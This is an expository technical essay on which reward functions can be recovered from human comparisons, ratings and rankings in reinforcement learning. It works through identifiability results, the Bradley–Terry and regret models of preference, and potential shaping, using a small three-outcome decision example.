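# Which reward functions can be recovered from ratings and rankings

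## Reward functions, feedback and what it means to recover one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions and learns which ones bring it the most reward over time. Someone has to supply that reward. In a game it can be the score, but most practical tasks have no ready formula for good behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) explains that engineers usually adjust a hand-written formula by trial and error until the agent behaves acceptably, and that the resulting reward may miss the real aim of the task.

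Reward learning is an alternative in which people judge examples of behaviour and an algorithm searches for a reward function (a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number, higher being better) that fits their judgements. But several reward functions usually fit equally well, and agents trained on different ones may act quite differently. Which reward functions fit best depends on the kind of judgement people gave and on the training objective, the quantity that the algorithm minimises.

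### States, returns and judgements

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, possibly a random one. A run through the process, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, is a trajectory, and a piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards:

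G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same policy can by chance produce different trajectories on different runs, so we measure a policy by its expected return, the average return over trajectories weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

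People who give feedback seldom score single steps. They judge whole trajectories or segments, commonly in one of three ways. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two trajectories. In a ranking, the person puts several in order. In a rating, the person assigns one trajectory to one of a fixed number of ordered classes, such as bad, neutral and good. Kharyal and colleagues favour ratings, partly because a single comparison yields only one bit of information and partly because it is purely relative. Someone comparing two poor trajectories can call them equally good but cannot report that both are poor.

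Ratings also contain comparisons, because they order any two trajectories that are in different classes, though not those in the same class. In every case the theory assumes that people judge trajectories by their returns under one particular reward function, the true reward.

### A small decision problem

Take an environment with a single choice and three possible outcomes, A, B and C. The safe action always leads to B. The risky action leads to A or to C, each with probability one half. After that the episode ends, so each trajectory has one outcome and its return is the reward for reaching that outcome. (Some papers, Kharyal and colleagues' among them, let the reward depend only on state and action. The example then needs one further step in which the agent collects the reward of the outcome it has reached, and all three returns pick up the same factor γ.)

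Two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, will serve throughout.

| | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Expected return, safe | Expected return, risky | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | risky |
| r₂ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | safe |

Both functions rank C above B and B above A. If neither made mistakes, a person with r₁ in mind and a person with r₂ in mind would give the same answer to every comparison of outcomes, but they want the agent to do opposite things. The two functions share the same ordinal information, meaning which outcome is better, but differ in cardinal information, meaning how much better it is.

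### Changes to a reward function that do not matter

Some differences between reward functions are harmless, and it is best to set them aside before counting what remains.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c. Each return G(τ) then becomes c·G(τ), and every expected return scales by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best.

A constant shift of return subtracts the same number k from the return of every trajectory. Each policy's expected return also falls by k, so again no policy overtakes another. Adding a constant d to the reward at every step has the same kind of effect if trajectories run forever, because every return rises by d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). If trajectories differ in length, a positive d raises the returns of longer ones more. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that Kharyal and colleagues used in their experiments, an episode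 can stop early when the robot falls, so a bonus on every step also rewards staying up.

The third change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the episode has ended. Then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over n steps the additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

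On an endless trajectory the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, leaving a shift of −Φ(s₀). This shift depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so it does not change how the agent's choices compare with one another. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the technique as a way to give a learning agent hints without changing what it should ultimately learn to do. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) later related it to a learner's initial guesses about the value of actions.

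Potential shaping shifts the returns of all whole trajectories from the same starting state by the same constant, so no comparison between them can reveal it. It can change which return is higher when trajectories have different starting states, or when short segments end in different places. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a converse in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the returns of two reward functions differ by the same constant on every trajectory that can occur from any starting state, then one reward function comes from the other by potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, apart from arbitrary changes to steps the agent can never reach.

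In the small decision problem there is one starting state and the outcomes have potential zero, so shaping can only move the returns of A, B and C up or down together. Scaling stretches them together. Neither affects the position of B between the other two, which one can write as

m = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)).

The value of m is 1/4 under r₁ and 3/4 under r₂. As long as C is better than A, the risky action is better when m is below 1/2, and the safe action is better when m is above 1/2. Scaling and shifting r₁ cannot produce r₂.

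Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than positive scaling and potential shaping can change which policy is optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. A guarantee for one environment allows many more changes than a guarantee for all environments. For example, moving B's return under r₁ from 1 to 4/3 raises m from 1/4 to 1/3, which is neither scaling nor shaping, yet the risky action is still better at even odds. If the risky action led to C with probability only 0.3, it would be worth taking only when m is below 0.3, and the same change would flip the decision.

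### Three sets of reward functions

When people ask whether feedback "recovers" the reward, they may have any of three sets in mind.

One is the consistent set, which contains every reward function that the learner can represent and that agrees with the feedback collected. The functions a learner can represent make up its hypothesis class. For a neural network, these are the functions that some setting of its weights produces. For ratings, Kharyal and colleagues define a reward function as agreeing with the feedback if, whenever the person put one trajectory in a lower class than another, the function gives the first a lower return. This definition doesn't restrict how the returns of two trajectories in the same class compare.

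Another set contains the reward functions that would remain possible even with unlimited feedback of a given kind, because they would all generate exactly the same data. If the functions in this set differ only by a particular kind of transformation, such as scaling, the reward function is identifiable up to that transformation. In the example, data that revealed only m and the fact that C beats A would identify the returns up to constant shifts and positive scaling.

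The last set contains all reward functions with the same optimal policies as the true one. It depends on the environment but not on the feedback.

Suppose that r₁ is the true reward and that a careful rater has so far made one comparison, C over A.

| Set | Condition on the returns | Contains r₂? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the one comparison | G(A) < G(C), with B anywhere | yes |
| Same answers to all error-free comparisons of outcomes | G(A) < G(B) < G(C) | yes |
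| Same optimal policy as r₁ at even odds | G(B) < (G(A) + G(C)) / 2 | no |

If raters make no mistakes, the consistent set contains the set that unlimited data would leave, because a function that agrees with the true reward on every possible question also agrees on the questions already asked. Further questions can only shrink the consistent set towards that limit. With three outcomes, two more comparisons, B over A and C over B, are enough to reach the limit, and further comparisons add no information. Coarser questions stop narrowing the set earlier. If the rater has only two classes and calls A and B bad and C good, then B may lie above or below A, and a reward function with returns 1, 0 and 4 for A, B and C fits as well as r₁.

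Mistakes can leave the set of consistent reward functions empty. If B is preferred to C in one answer and C to B in another, no reward function agrees with both. A learner then needs a model of how errors arise. Such a model can also add information, since the frequency of errors may depend on how far apart two returns are.

The set in the table's last row differs in kind from the others, and it can include functions very unlike the true one. Suppose A has a return of 4, B a return of 1 and C a return of 0. This reverses every comparison under r₁, yet the risky action is still worth 2 and the safe one 1. An observer who sees only that an agent takes the risky action therefore cannot tell which outcome it is hoping for.

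### When is the remaining ambiguity harmless?

Skalse and colleagues formalize this question by treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data the source would produce, such as a complete ordering of trajectories or a table of choice probabilities. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees f(R*), and a reasonable learner ends up with some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). Another function, g, represents how the learned reward will be used, and might return the optimal policies. The learned reward is good enough if g(R′) = g(R*).

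The source therefore suffices for the task when, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

To determine the optimal policies, unlimited data must rule out every reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write this condition as f ≤ g, where f is the data source and g is the set of optimal policies, and read it as "f is no more ambiguous than g". The relation can also compare two data sources, with g as the second source. If f ≤ g holds and g ≤ f does not, then f gives strictly more information about the reward than g.

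Error-free comparisons in the small decision problem do not meet the condition, as r₁ and r₂ show, but they still determine the best action for some raters. Whatever the gaps are, the safe action is best for a rater who puts B above both A and C, and worse for one who puts B below both. The order is insufficient only when B lies between A and C. Since the definition covers all reward functions, a source can fall short of f ≤ g and still be adequate for the person using it.

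Anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f. For example, the ordering of the outcomes follows from their returns, so it leaves open everything that a full list of returns leaves open. The relation is only partial, so for some pairs of sources, neither is less ambiguous than the other. Outcome order and observed optimal behaviour are such a pair, because the order distinguishes r₁ from its reversal but not from r₂, while behaviour distinguishes r₁ from r₂ but not from its reversal. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. Here, combining order and behaviour restricts m to between 0 and 1/2.

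The environment affects the choice through g. Let q be the probability that the risky action leads to C. The risky action is better exactly when q is greater than m, so r₁ and r₂ recommend different actions for every q between 1/4 and 3/4 and the same action outside that range. At q = 1, the risky action always leads to C, so knowing that C is better than B is enough to choose correctly, but a learner that must choose correctly for every q needs to know m exactly.

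Skalse and Abate (2024) restated the framework more fully in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and stated explicitly that it mainly describes learning in the limit of infinite data. Skalse and colleagues had left open how much information a dataset of a given size contains. The framework also does not address training objectives. It assumes that the learner finds a reward function compatible with the data, which a badly chosen objective can prevent.

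### Complete and minimal solution sets

Training minimises an objective, or loss, that measures how badly a reward function fits the data. The objective's solution set contains every reward function that attains the minimum. The solution set is complete if it contains every member of the consistent set, and minimal if it contains nothing else. If it is both, it equals the consistent set.

Either property can hold without the other. For example, suppose outcomes A, B and C have ratings 0, 1 and 2. A loss that is the same for every reward function has the entire hypothesis class as its solution set, which is complete but useless. A loss that measures the squared difference between each return and its rating has a single solution, with returns 0, 1 and 2. This solution set is minimal because its one member respects the order, but it is incomplete because it excludes r₁, r₂ and every other function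 with uneven gaps. It also fixes m at exactly 1/2, where the two actions tie, although nothing in the ratings supports equal gaps. A third loss counts the pairs of outcomes that a reward function fails to put in the right order, counting ties as failures. This loss is zero exactly when 0 < m < 1 and C is above A, so its solution set is complete and minimal.

Incompleteness is the more worrying of the two failures if the aim is to find the true reward, because the objective may rule that reward out, whereas a solution set that is too large still contains it. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the loss in their method R4 avoids both failures, under assumptions that include error-free ratings and a true reward within the hypothesis class.

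The solution set of the pair-counting loss may not be minimal if the assumption about the hypothesis class fails. Suppose the learner can represent only reward functions that treat A and C alike. No such function puts B strictly between them, so the consistent set is empty. Some functions still attain the lowest pair-counting loss, but none of them can be trusted, because none is consistent with the feedback.

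Both ideas already existed outside reward learning. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a program that tracks all the rules consistent with its training examples and removes any that new examples contradict, and applied it to chemical spectroscopy. The consistent set is a version space of reward functions, and it has the same weakness, since two contradictory examples can empty it.

Econometrics has a closer match for this vocabulary. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) defines the sharp identification region as the set of parameter values that could have generated the observed distribution. An outer region is a larger set that contains the sharp region and is often much easier to work out. It corresponds to a solution set that is complete but not minimal. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) formally defines a set as sharp if every value in it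 is consistent with some full account of the world that produces exactly the observed distribution. Any larger set containing it is still valid but not sharp.

The two comparisons differ in the data they assume. Identification analysis in econometrics assumes that the researcher knows the distribution behind the data, as if the data were unlimited. Molinari treats inference from a finite sample as a separate problem. Kharyal and colleagues define their consistent set on a finite collection of rated trajectories, so their result is about a version space and shares only its form with a sharpness result. An objective may be complete and minimal for a hundred ratings and still leave open many reward functions that another hundred would rule out.

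More ratings do not always help either, because completeness and minimality describe how an objective fits its data and do not limit how much the data leave undetermined. Skalse and Abate propose measuring that amount by the diameter of a set of reward functions, which is the greatest distance between any two of its members under a chosen distance measure. In the small decision problem, the distance can be the difference in m. Once a careful rater has ordered the three outcomes, m can still be anything between 0 and 1, so the diameter is 1, and asking the same questions again will never reduce it.

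If r₁ is true and the learner infers r₂, the agent takes the safe option and gets 1 when it could have expected 2, a loss of a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. If B is actually barely better than A and the learner places it above the midpoint, the agent loses almost half of that distance. The pair-counting loss is zero in both cases.

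## Pairwise comparisons with random errors

People who compare two trajectories sometimes pick the worse one, most often when the two are nearly equal. The usual model of such errors goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Applied to trajectories, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ at

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])).

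This is a logistic function of the difference in return. It equals one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as the return of τ₁ increases relative to the other. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, determines how quickly it does so. When β is near zero, both answers are about equally likely, and when β is very large, the person hardly ever errs.

In the small decision problem, take β = 1.

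| Comparison | Difference in return, r₁ | Frequency, r₁ | Difference in return, r₂ | Frequency, r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 73% | 3 | 95% |
| C over B | 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% |
| C over A | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |

Without errors, r₁ and r₂ produce the same answers, but with errors, it doesn't take many answers to tell them apart. If someone compares A and B twenty times, the probability that they choose B at least 18 times is about 6% under r₁ and about 93% under r₂. Comparing A and C would not help, since both functions put C ahead of A by 4.

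Solving the formula for the difference in return gives

G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = (1/β) log[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the frequency with which people prefer τ₁. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds. Under r₁ the odds of B over A are about 2.7 to 1, under r₂ about 20 to 1, and the logarithms of these numbers are 1 and 3. The errors therefore carry cardinal information that perfect answers would not.

In practice, a learner usually searches for the reward function with the lowest cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log P over the answers people gave, instead of tabulating frequencies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. If people prefer τ₁ with frequency p and a reward function predicts q, the average loss on that question is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. So if the data are unlimited and the hypothesis class contains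 the true reward, the solution set consists of the reward functions that reproduce every frequency in the data.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions those are for two collections of questions, treating β and the discount factor as known.

In Theorem 3.8, Skalse and colleagues assume that people compare all possible segments, of any length and from any state. The choice frequencies then determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The proof needs only comparisons between a single step and an empty segment, meaning a state in which nothing has happened yet. The empty segment has a return of zero, so if people prefer the step with frequency p, the step's reward is (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]. Only the rewards of transitions that the environment never makes remain undetermined. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result is this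 strong because the questions are so flexible. It is hard to say how a real person would compare a video clip with no clip at all.

Theorem 3.9 covers the more natural case in which people compare whole trajectories that begin in a starting state. The frequencies of their choices then determine the reward function up to potential shaping with the same potential k at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps the agent can never reach.

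The first of the proof's two stages compares every other trajectory with one chosen as a reference. The log-odds give each return relative to the reference's return. No comparison determines the reference's return, so all returns are known only up to one shared constant.

The second stage proves the converse mentioned earlier, that such a constant can only come from potential shaping. Suppose that two reward functions R and R′ have returns with G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = k for every whole trajectory ξ. Take a state s that the agent can reach by some path ζ of n steps, and let ξ be any continuation from s. The return of the path and continuation together is G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ), and likewise for G′. Subtracting and rearranging gives

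G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain ξ, so the difference is the same for all continuations from s. Call it Φ(s). Now let the continuation start with a step from s to s′. Its return is the reward of that step plus γ times the return of what follows, under R and R′ alike, so Φ(s) = R − R′ + γΦ(s′), or

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the formula for potential shaping. At a starting state, the path ζ is empty and Φ equals k. Once the episode has ended, both functions give zero reward, so Φ is also zero.

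Neither kind of remaining ambiguity changes the optimal policies in the environment where people made the comparisons. In the small decision problem, the frequencies determine m exactly, and therefore the right action for every q. But the comparisons contain no information about steps that the agent can take only in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues warn that the rewards the learner infers for those steps depend mostly on its built-in biases.

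### What the result needs

The theorems assume a known β. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be recovered, because doubling every return and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The value of m can still be recovered, because it is the log-odds of B over A divided by the log-odds of C over A, and β cancels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that the same trade-off between reward scale and noise level exists when the noise is normally distributed and varies from item to item.

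Assuming the wrong shape for the noise curve can do more damage. Suppose a rater errs one time in ten, however far apart the returns are. All three comparisons then come out at 90% under both r₁ and r₂. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model gets the best fit by placing B exactly halfway between A and C, and so concludes that the two actions are equally good. Since this rater's error rate doesn't depend on the distances between returns, the distances the learner infers come from its assumed model and not from the data.

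Smaller mistakes about the curve have smaller effects. Suppose r₁ is true and the noise is normal, with B beating A 73% of the time and C beating A 99.3% of the time. Inverting these two frequencies with the logistic formula gives an m of about 0.20 instead of 0.25, so the learner chooses wrongly only if q lies between those two numbers. At even odds, the learner hardly needs to know the curve. If the probability of a correct answer rises with the difference in return in the same way for all pairs, then m is below one half exactly when people prefer C to B more often than they prefer B to A. With a rich enough set of outcomes, comparing differences like this can reveal much more about the rewards. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that an ordering of the differences in utility, their word for reward, can fix the utilities up to a linear transformation under reasonable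 assumptions.

Real datasets most plainly fail to meet the next requirement, repetition. A frequency only exists if people answer the same question many times, but most comparisons in large datasets for training language models occur once. Suppose that a rater compares each pair among A, B and C once and answers correctly. Multiplying r₁ by ever larger numbers then brings the cross-entropy loss ever closer to zero without reaching it. No reward function minimises the loss, so the solution set is empty, even though many reward functions are consistent with the answers. Multiplying r₂ by ever larger numbers has the same effect, so the loss provides no reason to favour r₁ or r₂ over the other.

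According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the method works in practice largely because neural networks are smooth. A network has to give similar items similar scores, so answers to many similar questions can partly substitute for repeated answers to one. In their synthetic experiments, an ordinary Bradley–Terry learner inferred differences that correlated with the true ones. Their own method, ResponseRank, adds a second signal of how strong each preference is, such as how quickly the person answered, and fits it with Plackett–Luce, a model of noisy rankings. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the ordinary learner. On a real dataset of text comparisons, response times didn't help, but agreement among the four people who had judged each pair raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. This fits the theory, because four answers to one question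 give a crude estimate of how frequent each answer is.

Finally, the comparisons must connect the items. For a fixed list of items, a classical result cited by Kaufmann and colleagues says that a finite estimate exists only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In the three careful answers above, no chain of wins leads from A to C, so a finite estimate would exist only after the rater had made some mistakes. With unlimited noisy data, each item in a pair wins some of the time, so the pairs only need to link all the items into one network. If people only ever compare A with C, no amount of data can determine the position of B.

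Language-model training usually leaves such breaks. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt acts as the starting state and no comparison links different prompts. Adding a separate constant to the scores for each prompt therefore changes no probability. The best-scoring answer to each prompt also stays the same, but it is risky to read a score as an absolute measure of quality. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which poems are compared only with poems and code only with code, which offers no basis for ranking a poem against a program. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

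### Segments of equal length

Whole trajectories can be too long for people to judge, and datasets often contain short segments of equal length instead. Neither theorem covers this case. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using a definition of identifiability based on behaviour. Suppose a dataset contains every pair of n-step segments infinitely often. A preference model is identifiable if, for every n and every true reward function and discount factor, any reward function and discount factor that minimise the loss have the same optimal policies as the true ones. This definition is more lenient than the two theorems because it accepts any reward function that leads to the right behaviour, but it also requires success at every segment length, with the discount factor unknown.

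Knox and colleagues use the name "partial-return model" for Bradley–Terry applied to the sum of rewards within each segment. This model fails their test in three situations. One is when people make no errors, which the next section covers. The other two arise even with the right kind of noise.

Without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the return of every n-step segment by nc. The difference in return between any two such segments stays the same, and so do all the preference probabilities. But when episodes vary in length, as in Hopper, the constant affects behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Comparisons of equal-length segments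 cannot distinguish the two tasks, however many are collected.

Theorem 3.9 avoids this problem because it compares whole trajectories and fixes the reward at zero after an episode ends. A trajectory that reaches the goal in three steps receives the constant three times, and one that takes five steps receives it five times, so the constant affects the difference between their returns. Short segments give the same effect if they can continue past the end of the episode, with zero reward for each extra step. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in grid worlds with varying episode lengths when the constant was left unaddressed. They suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to the same length.

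Comparisons of one-step segments also don't reveal the discount factor γ. The return of a single step is its reward, since γ first appears in the second term of the sum. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 2. Waiting is better if 2γ² is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.71. People who compare single steps can reveal that the rewards are 1 and 2, but their answers don't depend on γ. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows γ.

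### Preferences based on regret

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge a segment only by the rewards inside it. They describe two segments showing a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Under the partial-return model, the first segment is more likely to be preferred, because the scrape lowers the total reward of the second. Most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

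Their alternative measures how far each action falls short of the best one. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return possible from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps. The regret model puts negative regret where Bradley–Terry has return:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)])).

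Knox and colleagues prove that this model is identifiable in their sense. The proof does not use the logistic curve. It requires only that people prefer the segment with lower regret more than half of the time and are evenly split when regrets are equal, so it also covers people who never err. With exhaustive data and no restriction on the hypothesis class, a reward function that minimises the loss reproduces all the preference probabilities, and therefore ranks the segments by regret in the same order as the true reward. The top-ranked segments have zero regret, which is possible only if every action in them is optimal. The state–action pairs in these segments therefore give all the optimal actions in every state, and these determine the optimal policies. If adding a constant to the reward at every step changes which actions are optimal, it also changes which segments have zero regret, so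 the preferences can be used to detect it.

The small decision problem shows a limit of this guarantee. Under r₁ the best expected return is 2, so the risky action has zero regret whether it leads to A or to C, and the safe action has a regret of 1. People prefer a risky segment to the safe one 73% of the time and are indifferent between A and C. Under r₂ they prefer the safe segment 73% of the time, so a learner can tell r₁ from r₂. But the reward function with returns 4, 1 and 0 for A, B and C yields the same preferences as r₁. If the risky action always led to C, it would still be the best action under r₁ but not under the other function. Noisy comparisons of returns would still identify the best action after such a change, but preferences based on regret are only guaranteed to identify it in the environment that people judged.

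Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, make a similar point with a lottery. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Comparisons based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, comparisons based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad decision, and both kinds of data together contain more information than either alone.

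Judging by regret is demanding because people must recognise good decisions and ignore luck. To test whether people do this, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rewards in a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and then asked them to compare segments. The regret model predicted their answers better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. But because the game was deterministic, the experiment did not test whether people ignore luck.

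### When the model and the people disagree

If people do judge by regret, most existing systems use the wrong model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such systems learn. The advantage of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the negative of its regret. The regret model compares sums of advantages just as the partial-return model compares sums of rewards, so a learner that assumes the partial-return model will recover advantages and treat them as rewards.

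Mistaking exact advantages for rewards does not change the optimal policies. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards can get at most zero from any state, and it does so by always choosing the best action, whatever discount factor it uses. Advantages are in effect the true rewards after potential shaping with V\* as the potential, which Ng and colleagues had already recommended as especially easy to learn from.

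Equal-length segments again fix the advantages only up to a constant per step, and if the highest value in each state is not zero, the agent may learn to end episodes early or prolong them. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues traced this behavior to loops, which are segments that return to the state where they began. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that does not discount can circle forever, and if all loops have negative totals, it will try to end the episode. They compared two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, treating it as a reward or choosing the action with the highest value. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals predicted the better method in 73 of them. Letting segments run past the end of the episode moved the highest values closer to zero, but not all the way.

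The same paper reinterprets how companies trained language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The training treated each response as a single step and ignored later turns of the conversation, as if γ were zero. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards. If the scores are advantages, choosing the response with the highest score is correct for any γ. The computation is identical in both cases, so its success does not show which interpretation is right.

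One could also try to change how people choose instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways in the delivery game. They showed people each segment's partial return or regret, trained them to work out one of the two, or only reworded the question. To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of answers that an error-free version of the intended model predicts, first for the control group and then for the treated group.

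| Treatment | Partial return, control → treated | Regret, control → treated |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. Displaying the numbers isn't possible in real use, because it requires knowing the true reward in advance. Training is more practical. Training in partial return carried over to a new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, though untrained people already followed regret fairly closely and had less room to improve.

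People who had trained on the partial return model and stayed in the same game followed it much more closely than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which training the raters cannot remove.

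## Comparisons and rankings without errors

Suppose a person ranks ten trajectories by return and makes no mistakes. The ranking implies an answer to each of the 45 possible comparisons between them, and those answers determine the ranking, because answers that agree with the returns cannot form a cycle. An error-free ranking therefore contains the same information as the comparisons it implies, including any ties. The only difference is that the ranking takes less work to collect, since the nine comparisons between neighbours imply the other 36.

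That information is only the order of the trajectories. If h is any strictly increasing function, G(τ) and h(G(τ)) put all trajectories in the same order, so they cannot be distinguished by rankings. Applying an h with h(0) = 0, h(1) = 3 and h(4) = 4 to the returns under r₁ gives the returns under r₂.

### Why order does not settle a gamble

Applying an increasing function to the rewards does not change which of two sure outcomes is better, but it can change whether a sure outcome is better than a gamble. Under both r₁ and r₂, the risky action averages 0 and 4 to give 2. The function h raises the reward of B from 1 to 3, so the risky action is best under r₁ and the action that gives B is best under r₂, even though every comparison between sure outcomes stays the same.

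*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a version with money. Someone who cares only about expected dollars prefers an even chance of $2,000,000 to a certain $900,000, while most people would take the certain sum. Both kinds of people would rank $2,000,000 above $900,000 and $900,000 above nothing.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If we know how often people choose B over A, we can work out the error-free answer by checking whether that frequency exceeds one half. But the error-free answer "B over A" doesn't show whether the frequency was 73% or 95%. The errors help only if their frequency depends on the gap in return, so they don't help if a rater errs one time in ten on every question.

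The advantage is also guaranteed only with unlimited data. If β is 10 instead of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose reward function is r₁ picks A over B about once in 22,000 answers. Until that happens, their answers look just like those of someone who never errs.

### What the order of segments and trajectories leaves open

In Theorem 3.10, Skalse and colleagues consider the complete, error-free order of all segments that an environment can produce, of any length and from any state. They show that multiplying the reward by a positive number or changing the reward of impossible steps preserves this order in every environment. Apart from changes to impossible steps, any change that preserves the order must be a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, which keeps the rewards of single steps in the same order and keeps zero rewards at zero.

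The second bound follows from comparing very short segments. Comparisons between one-step segments give the order of the rewards, and comparisons with an empty segment show which rewards are positive, zero or negative.

Where the ambiguity falls between the bounds depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe one with a single state and two actions, a₁ with a reward of 1 and a₂ with a reward of 1 + γ. Taking a₁ twice also returns 1 + γ, which ties with taking a₂ once. Any reward function with the same order must preserve the tie, so R(a₂) = (1 + γ)R(a₁) and only the scale is free. (Their printed proof has the two actions the wrong way round in this equation.)

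In the small decision problem, no segment contains two non-zero rewards, so there are no such ties. If r₁ is the true reward function, the order of segments establishes that A is worth zero, B more than zero and C more than B, but it does not rule out r₂. Skalse and colleagues' example of the looser bound is less informative because only one possible step has a non-zero reward, and every zero-preserving monotonic transformation of a single positive number is a rescaling.

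Theorem 3.11 covers whole trajectories that begin in a starting state. Their error-free order does not change under positive scaling of the reward, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, or changes to the reward for steps the agent can never reach. The last two preserve the order because they do not change the frequencies of noisy choices, which determine the error-free answers. Positive scaling preserves it because every return is multiplied by the same positive factor.

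Unlike Theorem 3.9, this result is only a bound. Skalse and colleagues remark that in some environments, other changes to the reward also preserve the order. The small decision problem is one of these environments, since r₁ and r₂ give the same order but no combination of scaling and shaping turns r₁ into r₂.

Skalse and Abate later proved an exact result, but for a larger collection of questions. They let people compare every infinite sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment could never produce. If γ is at least 1/2 and two reward functions put all these sequences in the same order, then

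G₁(ξ) = b·G₂(ξ) + a

for every sequence ξ, with b positive. The two reward functions then differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping.

To see why, we can scale and shift the rewards so that the worst single step is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. A sequence made only of these two steps has a return equal to a sum of selected powers of γ. When γ is at least 1/2, each power is no larger than the sum of all later ones, so the possible sums fill the whole range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), which contains every return. Each sequence therefore ties with some sequence of best and worst steps, and the pattern of those steps determines its return exactly. A second reward function with the same order has the same best and worst steps and the same ties, so its returns can differ from the first function's only by a scale factor and a constant.

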